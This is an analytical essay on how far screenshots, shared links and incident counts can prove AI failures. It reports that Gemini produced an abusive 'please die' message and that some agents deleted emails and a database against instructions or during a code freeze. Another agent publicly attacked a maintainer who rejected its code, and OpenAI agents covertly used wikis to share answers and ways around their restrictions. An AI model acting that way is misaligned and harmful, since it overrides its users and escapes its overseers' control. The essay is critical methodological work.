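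If no overview appeared, the test software waited a minute and tried again, up to several times. Oumi analysed only overviews whose citations it could match to exact passages, so the percentages presumably describe fewer than 4,326 overviews. Sampling error is still a minor concern, because even with only 1,000 overviews in each round, chance alone would produce a six-point difference less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

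A bigger worry is that one AI system was marking another's answers. Oumi had people check a small sample of the judgements and allowed for the error rates they found. The test also measures the average failure rate over many questions, not how likely any one question is to get a wrong answer. The Times noted that the same query could get an accurate answer and an inaccurate one seconds apart.

Google's spokesman Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google preferred SimpleQA Verified, its own fact-checked selection of about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. This reasonably answers the complaint about mistakes, but not the one about what people search for, since both sets consist of the same sort of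 question.

That second complaint undermines the most quoted figure in the article, that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that overviews get ordinary questions wrong as often as SimpleQA questions. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, of 146 million results pages. In that analysis, 44.1% of medical queries had overviews, more than double the overall rate. An overall rate below about 22% would reduce the estimate to about 11 million wrong answers an hour or less, before any allowance for ordinary questions being easier than SimpleQA's.

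Oumi also found that correct answers were becoming harder to check. The cited pages failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. About a third of individual claims lacked support. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reported a much lower figure from a different analysis, one claim in nine. Different questions and standards of support could easily explain the gap.

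## Gemini's "please die" message and its shared link

Someone who gets a bad AI Overview usually has only a screenshot as evidence. Users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, can also create a shared link, which opens a copy of the conversation on Google's site. In November 2024, such a link accompanied a Gemini message so hostile that some readers suspected a hoax even after opening the link.

The user was a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, he was getting help with homework about ageing adults, and his sister was next to him. After about 20 prompts, Gemini produced a paragraph of abuse that ended "Please die. Please." His sister posted screenshots and the link on Reddit. Morales wrote in *Gemini AI tells the user to die* that the poster had also reported the message to Google.

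In CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die"*, the student said he had used Gemini several times before without trouble and had asked nothing that warranted such a reply. Anyone who opened the shared link could check the second claim. His last prompt consisted of true/false questions copied from a test, about children who live with their grandparents and whether people's social networks grow as they begin to age.

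### Suspicions that outlived the link

The link ruled out a quick edit in a browser and largely answered the complaint about cropping. According to Google's help page on shared links, a user can share either a single prompt and response or the entire chat. The shared page had about 20 prompts, so it must have shown the entire chat as it stood when the student's family created the link.

The remaining possibility was that something the shared page didn't show had prompted the message. Al-Sibai, in *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User*, reported suspicions that the student had built a Gem to misbehave, or had inserted a message and then hidden it. A Gem is a customised version of Gemini with standing instructions that the user writes. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* suggested that Gemini might have read instructions in a Google Docs file that the shared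 page didn't display.

Google's rules for shared links are relevant to both theories, but they have changed. Under one version of the help page, a shared chat carries the name of any Gem behind it, and nobody else can continue a chat made with a Gem. Other people did continue this chat, so that version would rule out a Gem. An older version doesn't mention Gems, but it bars users from sharing a chat if Gemini generated any part of it using Google Workspace, the office suite that includes Docs. This counts against the theory about a hidden file. Each version undermines only one theory, and because neither is dated, it is unclear which rules applied in November 2024.

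The student's last prompt contains the stray word "Listen", which led some readers to suspect a spoken instruction. A more ordinary explanation is that the student copied the word from a test website along with the question, since such sites often have a button with that label that reads questions aloud. The shared link can't rule out a spoken instruction that left no text, but there is no good evidence of one.

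The link was most useful for checking a theory about pasted text. In *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die."*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user argued that the student had been cheating on an online test, had accidentally pasted in extra text from the test page, and deserved the reply. Anyone can read the pasted text through the link, and it does look like part of a test. But it contains no request for abuse, and pasting in homework questions is a very common use of a chatbot. Even if the student was cheating, the pasted text wasn't a provocation that would excuse the output.

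People also used the full conversation to look for causes. In *why is gemini telling the user to die*, an online discussion, one reader thought that the long run of repetitive questions resembled a science-fiction plot in which an AI finally snaps. Another noticed that several questions were about abuse and suggested that Gemini was giving an example of verbal abuse. Someone could test the second idea by running the conversation many times both with and without the questions about abuse and comparing how often a hostile reply appears, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

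### Continuing the conversation

A button at the bottom of the shared page let readers continue the chat from their own accounts, and some did.

According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, one user posted on X that they had replied to the hostile message with "But I don't want to", and Gemini's first response was that it would be best for everyone if the user did. Gemini offered several drafts of each reply at the time, and other drafts were hostile too. PPC Land describes all three drafts as harmful in one place, but in another it describes the third as offering crisis resources. A user called sasuke_420 reported that the bad responses came up "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space", meaning a space at the end of the prompt, and that waiting a short time or switching to another account seemed to stop them.

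PPC Land overstated the evidence by calling this independent verification. The evidence is a handful of posts and screenshots, with no count of attempts. "Pretty often" could mean two tries out of three or ten out of fifty. It also isn't clear which prompt the space followed.

The claim about the space has some support. In 2020, one of GPT-3's arithmetic answers changed when a trailing space was removed, and there is a better-documented case from a newer Gemini model. In *Trailing space deterministic, comfirmed A/B test*, a programmer described running one prompt about 60 times on the same photograph, with Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 0. The task was to mark the position of every object, and in 80% of runs the model missed the same three objects out of 156. This had not happened in 15 to 20 earlier runs, and the only difference the programmer found was a trailing space in the newer prompt.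 In 20 further runs, apparently without the space, the fault appeared once.

A drop from 80% to 5% is far too large to be luck, but the programmer also changed the timing, which may explain part of it. The one fault came when requests were five seconds apart, and none came in the 15 runs spaced a minute apart. The test also used a different model and task, so it makes sasuke_420's report more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

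### Before the message or after it

Resuming a conversation is a much better test than typing its last prompt into a new chat. Suppose the student's last prompt, on its own, gets a hostile reply once in a million runs. The earlier conversation may have made no difference, in which case the student was extremely unlucky, or it may have raised the chance to 5%. A sceptic who types the prompt into a new chat 100 times will almost certainly see nothing hostile in either case, and so can't tell which is true.

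Now suppose the sceptic runs the prompt 100 times with the whole earlier conversation in place. If the conversation made no difference, the chance of seeing at least one hostile reply is about 1 in 10,000. If it raised the failure probability to 5%, the chance is

$$1-0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

A hundred resumed runs would therefore come close to settling the question.

The people on X instead added a new prompt after the hostile message, so that message was part of the text Gemini was continuing. A model that continues text is more likely to produce abuse when its last reply was abusive. The further drafts show that Gemini could stay hostile for more than one reply and that Google's safety filters didn't reliably stop it, but they provide little evidence about how likely the first message was.

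To test that, someone would have to cut the conversation off just before the hostile message and run the last prompt again. Programmers can come close by sending Gemini the earlier prompts and replies as text through Google's API, but they would lack any system prompt that Google uses in the app. They would also need the right model, and MSPoweruser reported only that it "seems to be" Gemini 1.5 Flash.

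Two conversations that look identical may give the model different text. In *Major Security Bug*, a user of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, reported that reloading a saved conversation made Gemini 2.5 Pro fetch a new copy of an attached Google Doc. Any edits the owner had made since the original conversation would then change the text the model received.

A later report, *Anomalous Tokens on Gemini 3.0 Pro*, describes a failure deep into a long conversation and an attempt to rerun a prompt from before it. Its author was writing instructions for a piece of biology software and asked Gemini how to install it by hand. Gemini produced gibberish in several languages, including one line repeated perhaps hundreds of times. The visible summary of its reasoning began with tumours, which were unrelated to the conversation.

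The author then deleted the prompt, entered and deleted some placeholder text, and entered the original prompt again to recreate exactly the same context. This time Gemini answered normally.

That result is compatible with what happened in the "please die" conversation, though it may look like the opposite. The users on X left the bad output in the context and got more like it. In the Gemini 3.0 Pro report, the bad output was removed from the context, and the next answer was fine.

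One clean rerun is also weak evidence that the gibberish was a rare accident. If the deletions restored the original context, the rerun shows only that this context probably didn't produce gibberish nearly every time.

A commenter also tried and failed to get the gibberish from Gemini 3 Pro at temperatures 1 and 0. But the post didn't include the long conversation, so the commenter was running a different test. Another reader later asked Gemini about some of the strange phrases, and it cited the post. As with the invented hot-dog championship, publishing a result had changed what later testers would see. Turning off web search, as one commenter advised, avoids that problem.

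### What Google's admission settled

Google told CBS News that the "please die" message was an example of the "non-sensical" responses that language models sometimes give. It said the message violated its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. In a second statement, to the Australian technology magazine Information Age, Google called the message "an isolated incident, specific to this conversation". It said it was working to disable further sharing or continuation of the conversation while it investigated.

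The first statement confirmed that Gemini had produced the message. The link had already given outsiders strong evidence of this, but Google could presumably look up what its system had received and returned. It also had good reason to expose a hoax, as it had done with the fake AI Overviews six months earlier. Al-Sibai pointed out that Google didn't blame the user's behaviour when asked about the suspicions. Google never expressly ruled out a Gem or a hidden instruction, so the absence of either is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

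More recently, spinalpandora50 complained in *Gemini 3.1 Went Off The Rails* of random text in a long conversation. A reply on Google's forum asked for the "trajectory IDs" so that engineers could investigate. These presumably identify stored runs, which an outsider could not look up even with the IDs.

Google's admission is more convincing than its description of the message as "non-sensical". That word fits the gibberish from Gemini 3.0 Pro much better than a fluent, grammatical paragraph addressed to the reader. The student and his sister objected to it, and she said such a message could push someone who was alone and considering self-harm "over the edge".

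"Isolated" is a claim about frequency, and Google gave no count to support it. "Specific to this conversation" suggests instead that something in the context made the message more likely, so the probability of failure within that conversation may have been high even if the overall rate was tiny. Google's decision to stop people continuing the chat "to protect our users" also makes more sense if further hostile replies were a real possibility. The version of the statement that Google posted on X, printed in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, referred to "these responses" in the plural.

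Disabling continuation was a reasonable precaution, but it would also prevent the only experiment that ordinary users could run on the original conversation. Disabling the link altogether would also remove the evidence. In *Google Gemini Goes Evil*, Killian found the page still available after CBS published its story. Google could have protected users just as well by removing the button for continuing the chat and leaving the page readable.

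Researchers have since treated the incident as genuine. The AI Incident Database lists it with the URL of the shared conversation, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI incidents, includes it as a case of toxic content.

### Whether a shared link can be faked

Researchers disagree about how far to trust shared links. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, wrote that links are highly reliable evidence because they "cannot be doctored or faked". Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, argued that links often point to data on the provider's server that can change, and that a provider could replace, remove, reorder or omit parts of what the user meant to share. They proposed using a record that both the user and the provider sign cryptographically.

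Much of this disagreement is about who might fake a conversation. A user can't write words into a page on Google's servers, but Google could add words or quietly remove them. That hardly matters in the "please die" case, because Google had no motive to invent a message that embarrassed it. It would matter if a provider produced a conversation in its own defence, for example to show that a user had ignored a warning.

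Shaffer Shane and colleagues' claim is also too strong if "doctored" includes leaving things out. Google's help page gives a fair idea of what a reader of a shared Gemini chat can and cannot see:

| Part of the conversation | On the shared page? |
|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | One exchange or the whole chat, as the sharer chooses |
| Uploaded images | Yes |
| Name of a Gem | Yes |
| A Gem's instructions | Only if the sharer includes them |
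| Anything added or edited after sharing | No |
| The sharer's name | Google doesn't add it |
| Saved memory and custom instructions | Not mentioned |
| Discarded drafts and earlier wordings of a prompt | Not mentioned |
| Model settings, such as temperature | Not mentioned |

A sceptic would most want to know about the items that the help page doesn't mention. If a user had saved an instruction telling Gemini to be cruel whenever a certain phrase came up, and the shared page left that instruction out, the page would be an authentic record of what Gemini wrote but give a false impression of why.

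Deleting messages may be another loophole. If a user shares a chat and then deletes part of it from their activity history, Google takes the link down. The help page doesn't cover deleting part of a chat before sharing it. Someone might ask Gemini to recite an insult, delete the request, and share what remained. Whether this would work depends on how Google builds the shared page. Xing and colleagues make the broader point that editing, regenerating and deleting messages leaves it unclear what the "true" history of a conversation is.

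A shared link may also stop working before readers can check it. By default, Google deletes public links six months after their creation, and users can delete their own at any time. Google's guide for administrators, *Turn Conversation sharing on or off*, says that sharing through public links is off by default for the organisations they manage. An employee who gets an abusive or dangerous reply from Gemini on a work account may therefore have to publish a screenshot instead.

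## Counting incidents from screenshots posted on X

The shared link to Gemini's "please die" message was good evidence that the message was real, but it didn't show how often such messages occur. In *Scheming in the wild*, published in April 2026, Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to go further by collecting such evidence in bulk. They searched X for posts showing AI systems misbehaving and counted 698 separate incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

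The researchers were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A goal is misaligned if it differs from the intentions or interests of the system's developers or deployers. The pursuit is covert if the system conceals its activities, aims or abilities from the people overseeing it. The 698 incidents are only "scheming-related", a looser category that also includes incidents showing just misalignment or just covertness.

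Many of the incidents involve agents, which are language models that can use tools to edit files, run commands or send email. An agent that deletes a folder against its user's instructions counts as scheming-related even if it doesn't hide what it did.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

To enter the collection, a post had to mention AI and contain an image or a link to a shared chat. It also needed a word associated with scheming, such as "lie" or "without permission", or a sign of shock, such as "wtf" or a skull emoji. A cheap, fast language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, then discarded clearly irrelevant ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images of the remaining posts and scored each from 0 to 9.

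| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Passed the first screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Left after removing duplicates | 698 | 78% |

To score 5, a post must show clear evidence, in a transcript or screenshot, of behaviour that looks misaligned, covert or both, and a scheming-related explanation must be more plausible than a mundane one. But a 5 also means that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor, or there are some doubts about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, so about three-quarters have at least one of these weaknesses by the study's own standard. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents and a threshold of 7 only 30, and no post scored 9.

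Removing duplicates mattered because people can post about the same incident on X for weeks. In February 2026, an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, deleted or archived hundreds of Summer Yue's emails while ignoring repeated commands to stop. That incident accounts for 112 of the 895 posts, and the study correctly counts it once.

It also made the opposite mistake. Five posts about Replit, a coding service, became five incidents, although the study's appendix describes two of them as later reports of events already on the list and another as a round-up. The reason for separating them was that they spanned 93 days. One of the events, the deletion of a company's database during a code freeze, also seems to be the one that Fortune had reported in July 2025, almost three months before the collection began. A few errors like these barely change a total of 698, but they do mean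 that the dates are dates of posts, which may be well after the events. (The appendix calls this final check a manual review, but its list of software gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.)

Duplication can also occur later, when the press covers a study. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents in the news. Its entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* counts press coverage of this study as a separate AI incident. The monitor's AI software labelled most articles about the study as reporting an incident, but labelled one as reporting only a hazard, on the grounds that no direct harm had been reported.

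### What the scoring check measured

Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the scores on 52 posts, chosen to include examples of each behaviour and posts that showed none. Two human experts scored every post and discussed any scores that were more than two points apart. The average of their scores became the standard. Nine language models then each scored the same posts three times.

The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa:

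$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of posts that one rater scored $i$ and the other scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the same scores were paired at random. Because the gaps are squared, a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

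Agreement between the two experts was 0.70, meaning their squared disagreements were 30% as large as random pairing would produce. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.77 against the experts' average. It was also the most consistent from run to run, at 0.98, so sampling had little effect on its scores.

If the experts' errors were independent and about equally large, a third expert of the same quality would be expected to get about 0.76 against the average of their scores, so the model's 0.77 is roughly what another human would have got. It doesn't show that the model was a better judge than the experts, because an average of two people's scores contains less error than either person's alone and is therefore easier to agree with.

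A larger concern is how rare the incidents are. Only about one in 205 of the posts that passed the first screening scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a passing score to three worthless posts in every thousand, it would produce about 550 false reports, well over half of the 895. A test on 52 posts would probably not contain any such mistakes.

Kappa also doesn't measure whether a post is authentic. The experts and the models had the same text and images, so all of them would give a skilful forgery a high score. Their ratings of what every screenshot showed could agree perfectly even if half the screenshots were fake.

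### Four ways a report can mislead

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways in which a report might be misleading, with a remedy for each.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Someone faked the transcript | The scoring model filters out promotions, scams, memes and jokes, and judges whether the evidence is plausible |
| The user made false or exaggerated claims about a real transcript | The model lowers the score if the context is unclear, the user may have misread the behaviour, or the prompt may explain it |
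| The behaviour was an ordinary error | The model assumes an ordinary error when in doubt |
| The behaviour came from an experiment | The model flags experiments, and the count leaves them out |

All four remedies are instructions to the model that scores the posts, and none adds information from outside the posts. They should work well against a fake that looks like a joke, but not against one that looks like a serious bug report. Editing a chat window in a browser is as easy as editing an AI Overview, and a command-line session is plain text that anyone can type. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some reports may still be inauthentic. They suggest contacting the posters when more certainty is needed, and say they looked into the background of some incidents.

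The scoring model didn't always follow its instructions either. It was supposed to give a score of 0 to any post without a transcript, but one of the study's published examples has none. In that example, an agent had reportedly published malicious software packages to a public registry, and the evidence was an email exchange with a malware expert. The exchange may well be better evidence than a screenshot, but the post should still have scored 0.

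Several of the published examples rely on a confession. In one, an agent recommended a design that would have kept it at the centre of a larger system. When the user confronted it, it "admitted" that this was a "control bias" and not a technical necessity. But the accusation was part of the prompt, and a model that tends to agree with its users could well produce the same confession if the accusation were false. A simple test would be to accuse the agent of several things it hadn't done and count how many it admitted.

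The study also warns that chains of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer, don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Alarming words in one are therefore weaker evidence than an alarming action.

### The comparison with drug reactions

Shaffer Shane and colleagues defend their use of unverified reports by comparing it with the Yellow Card scheme, in which people in Britain report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator. The regulator can't be sure that a drug caused any particular patient's rash, but a pattern across many reports can reveal a problem.

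A pattern in drug reports can emerge even when nobody knows how many people take the drug. Suppose 4% of the reports about one drug mention a rash, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs. That difference is a good reason to investigate, because most of what leads people to file reports probably affects all the drugs. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many patients get a rash.

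The comparison is a reasonable defence of looking at the posts, but the Yellow Card scheme has advantages that a search of X lacks. Its forms have a field for the medicine the patient took, and the regulator can ask the reporter further questions, look up how often doctors prescribe the medicine, and commission a proper study. People who post frightening screenshots may also gain followers, an incentive that Yellow Card reporters don't have.

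Reports about a drug can increase after news coverage, even if the drug is no more dangerous than before. The story about Yue's inbox could likewise have prompted other people to post about things their own agents had done weeks earlier.

### Whether incidents really rose fivefold

The most widely repeated result was a rise from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. In the study's main test, the chance that random day-to-day variation would produce so large a difference was about one in 190 billion. But people may have been posting more about AI in general, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise with two baselines. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449. The number that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3 (1.39 in the appendix).

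Incidents therefore rose nearly three times as fast as posts about possible scheming. In a regression over the whole period, incidents grew by about 47% a month. Controlling for the two kinds of post lowers that estimate to about 27% a month, so talk about AI explains only part of the rise.

Neither baseline measures how much people were using agents. The expected number of incidents in a month can be written as

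$$N = R \times p \times s$$

where $R$ is the number of times people run agents, $p$ is the failure probability, and $s$ is the chance that a failure ends up in a post that passes the scoring. If $R$ tripled over the five months and $s$ rose by 64%, $N$ would rise 4.9 times without any change in $p$. The baselines can correct for part of a change in $s$, but they say little about $R$, because someone who starts running agents all day may never post about them.

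$R$ probably grew a lot. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, after the collection had begun, so nobody could have posted about an OpenClaw agent in the first month. By the last month, OpenClaw agents were behind both the most-discussed incident and the highest-scoring one. Several new models designed for agents also came out during the period. The figures are compatible with later models being more prone to misbehave, less prone, or about the same.

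Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that more use of agents or changes in what people report could explain the rise, and that they lack the "denominator data" needed to estimate the models' propensity to scheme. They also think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than 698, since many users never post and many companies forbid it. That seems right, but the trend in posted incidents matches the trend in all incidents only if the share that goes unposted stayed the same.

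### Lessons from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau, Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, had already criticised the use of anecdotes as evidence of scheming. It compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. It argued that the ape researchers had been too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory to test, and that much of the work on scheming had the same faults.

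In a famous anecdote from that period, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Some people thought she had invented a name for the swan, but sceptics replied that she might have named the water and then the bird. To decide between these explanations, one would want to know how many other pairs of signs Washoe had made, including the meaningless ones that nobody wrote down.

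The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied videotapes of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied ones a teacher had just made. A list of Nim's signs would not have shown this, just as a cropped screenshot leaves out an earlier prompt.

*Scheming in the wild* is partly a response to this criticism, and the same institute helped to fund it. It addresses the complaint that researchers contrive their experiments to produce bad behaviour, because most of these users apparently just wanted some work done. But the complaint about anecdotes still applies to the 698 incidents, which people posted on X because something startled them.

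Shaffer Shane and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that some incidents are "real-world proofs of existence" for behaviour previously seen mainly in experiments. One authentic case is enough to support this claim, so checking a few incidents thoroughly would be better than counting hundreds. Two incidents, one in their collection and one discovered later, have plenty of evidence that doesn't depend on a screenshot.

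### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

The only incident that scored 8 took place in February 2026. An OpenClaw agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice".

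The proposal and the attack were both public, and Shambaugh wrote his own account of what had happened. Any reader could compare them, and nobody needed a screenshot to establish that this text existed. The objections that someone had faked or cropped the output were therefore weak.

A public post doesn't show who decided to publish it, so a person could still have told the agent to do it. The agent's owner later released its system prompt, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say was not explicitly designed to cause this sort of behaviour. They conclude that malicious prompting was probably not the explanation.

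The prompt is useful evidence, but it came from the agent's owner, who had the most to lose if the attack had been deliberate. The owner could have sent other instructions or edited the prompt before releasing it. A prompt can also encourage an agent to be combative without mentioning blog posts or maintainers. Records of every instruction the agent received and every action it took would help much more. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends which information developers and deployers should keep for investigators.

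The incident also doesn't show how likely the agent was to fail this way. Someone with the system prompt and the same model could estimate that by recreating the situation privately, rejecting the agent's code a few hundred times, and counting how often it responded with a personal attack.

### The messages on a German wiki

Seetharaman and Satter reported the other case, which involved no user, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September 2026). Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents used the site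 as a message board to share answers to timed research tasks and advice on getting around their restrictions.

If a visitor had posted a screenshot in June of one of these pages, signed by a user called "OpenAIResearcher", it would have looked like a prank, since anyone can choose that name. The researchers had much more evidence because a wiki keeps its edit history. They used that history to rebuild pages that a moderator had deleted, and they also examined public server logs.

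About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service that OpenAI sometimes uses. This is weak evidence by itself, because many other companies use Azure too. The timing was stronger evidence, because visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco first appeared on the site on 21 June and the editing stopped the next day. A prankster might have picked the names and rented the computers, but would have had no obvious reason to stop then.

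OpenAI first told Reuters that it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it hadn't seen. The day after the story appeared, it published a statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. In the statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible, referring to "the 'wiki incident,' where our agents wrote to several internet sites". It said it had considered the incident similar to examples of misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents.

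The statement left out when OpenAI had learned of the activity. Reuters' sources said that officials had known for weeks, and the visits from OpenAI's network suggest that somebody at the company knew in June. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when.

A single lucky discovery might account for thousands of edits, because once one agent had found a way to write to the wiki, others could read its messages and copy the method. The number of messages therefore doesn't measure the number of independent failures. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of agents that had the same opportunity, including those that never posted, and only OpenAI could supply that number. The agents' exact instructions weren't public either, but the researchers inferred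 that OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web and not to write to it.

A search for screenshots on X would probably have missed all this, because the agents were working on OpenAI's own tasks and had no customers to notice anything odd. Even if someone had posted a page, *Scheming in the wild* would probably not have counted it, because the paper leaves out behaviour from tests and experiments.

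Other investigators soon looked for more sites by searching for the same odd usernames and strings of text. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed six sets of findings in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. The totals differed, but everyone they spoke to had found more than ten sites. Reuters couldn't verify each claim. The evidence for some of these sites is much thinner than for DseWiki. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, most of the volunteers' finds were a handful of posts, and the volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company.

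On 16 September, OpenAI published the reporting standard it had promised, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, and outsiders can't tell from the six reports how many other cases OpenAI considered and left out.

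## How many attempts lie behind the examples in copyright suits against OpenAI

OpenAI, too, complains of selective publication. It says the people suing it for copyright infringement have shown the courts the prompts that worked and left out the many that failed.

The best-known examples come from The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Exhibit J to its complaint (The New York Times, 2023) contains 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing the newspaper's articles. For each example, the newspaper gave GPT-4 the first part of an article and compared GPT-4's continuation with the rest of the article. Every example contained large spans of identical text.

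### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI replied in a blog post on 8 January 2024, accusing the Times of "not telling the full story" (Metz, 2024). It called regurgitation (reproducing text from the training data) "a rare bug" and suggested that the Times had cherry-picked its examples. OpenAI also complained that the Times had refused to share any examples before suing, and said the reproduced text seemed to come from years-old articles that had spread to other websites.

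In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's case. It said the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that this person had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" and "deceptive prompts" to get the examples, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024). In the motion, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Because It Cannot Sue ChatGPT for Mimicry*, OpenAI also said the outputs came from its API, the interface for programmers, not ChatGPT. The Times hadn't disclosed its settings or whether it had used a system prompt.

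According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), the Times answered that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough to produce the rest. That answers the charge of deception well, but it doesn't show how many prompts failed. It also doesn't describe every example. Techdirt's *The NY Times Lawsuit Against OpenAI* points out that one prompt in Exhibit J contained the article's web address, its headline and its first seven and a half paragraphs, which is more than most people trying to read an article for free would have.

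### What the number of attempts would change

The Times's 100 examples show that GPT-4 could reproduce the text, but not how often. The prompts worked every time if the Times made 100 attempts, and 0.2% of the time if it made 50,000.

Choosing the best of many attempts can't explain how a model reproduced an article's text. Even if a model that had never seen the article could guess each token correctly half the time, which is generous, its chance of getting a 130-token passage (roughly 100 words) right would be $0.5^{130}$, or about 1 in $10^{39}$. It would almost certainly still fail in 50,000 attempts. By contrast, GPT-3 could easily answer a two-option question about grape juice correctly by luck.

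For the same reason, the missing system prompt matters less here than hidden context usually does. OpenAI suggested that it might have contained, for example, an instruction to act like a Times reporter and reproduce articles word for word. A model that hadn't memorised an article couldn't follow that instruction. The hidden prompt would completely discredit an example only if it contained the text that the model reproduced.

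One verbatim output is therefore good evidence that OpenAI trained the model on the article and that the model retained part of it. The output may itself be an infringing copy. The failed attempts hardly matter to these questions.

They matter much more to fair use, OpenAI's main defence. American law allows some copying without permission, and courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. A chatbot that regularly gave readers whole articles would compete with the newspaper, but one that did so in one conversation in a million would be unlikely to cost it many subscribers. (Damages can depend on yet another number. American law sets statutory damages per work and not per copy, so what counts is how many different articles came out.)

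Even an exact count of attempts would not show what the 0.2% meant. The Times might have tried 50,000 articles once each and found 100 that GPT-4 reproduces nearly every time, which would mean that the model had memorised a few articles thoroughly. Or it might have tried 100 articles 500 times each and got one hit from each, which would mean that the model reproduced each of them occasionally. Running each of the 100 published prompts a few dozen more times before OpenAI changed the model would have distinguished the two.

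OpenAI's figure of "tens of thousands" of attempts is vague. It could mean 20,000, a success rate of 0.5%, or 90,000, a rate of 0.11%. OpenAI may have taken the figure from its own records. In a July motion, News Plaintiffs (2026), the name the Times and four other news publishers use in court, wrote that OpenAI had searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples shortly after the Times sued. They also accuse OpenAI of destroying virtually all of its API logs. If that is true, the fullest record of the attempts may now be in the Times's own files.

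### Tremblay v. OpenAI and the failed prompts

A ruling in another suit suggests that OpenAI might struggle to get those files. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a class action in California, authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books. As evidence, they attached prompts asking ChatGPT to summarise the books, and its summaries, according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). OpenAI demanded their other tests, including the prompts that hadn't supported their case, along with their account settings and any notes on their testing methods.

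The failed prompts could have been more informative here than in the Times case, because a model can summarise a novel accurately if it was trained on reviews of the novel but not on the novel itself. If ChatGPT had summarised the widely reviewed books well and failed on the obscure ones, that would suggest it had learned from reviews. A reader who saw only the successes would miss this pattern.

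On 24 June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to hand over everything from their tests, eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024) reported. Magistrate judges handle disputes before trial, and a district judge can overrule them. Illman reasoned that the authors had given up any right to keep their tests private when they relied on some of them. The authors argued that OpenAI could run its own tests. Illman replied that OpenAI couldn't replicate theirs without the exact prompts and settings, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025).

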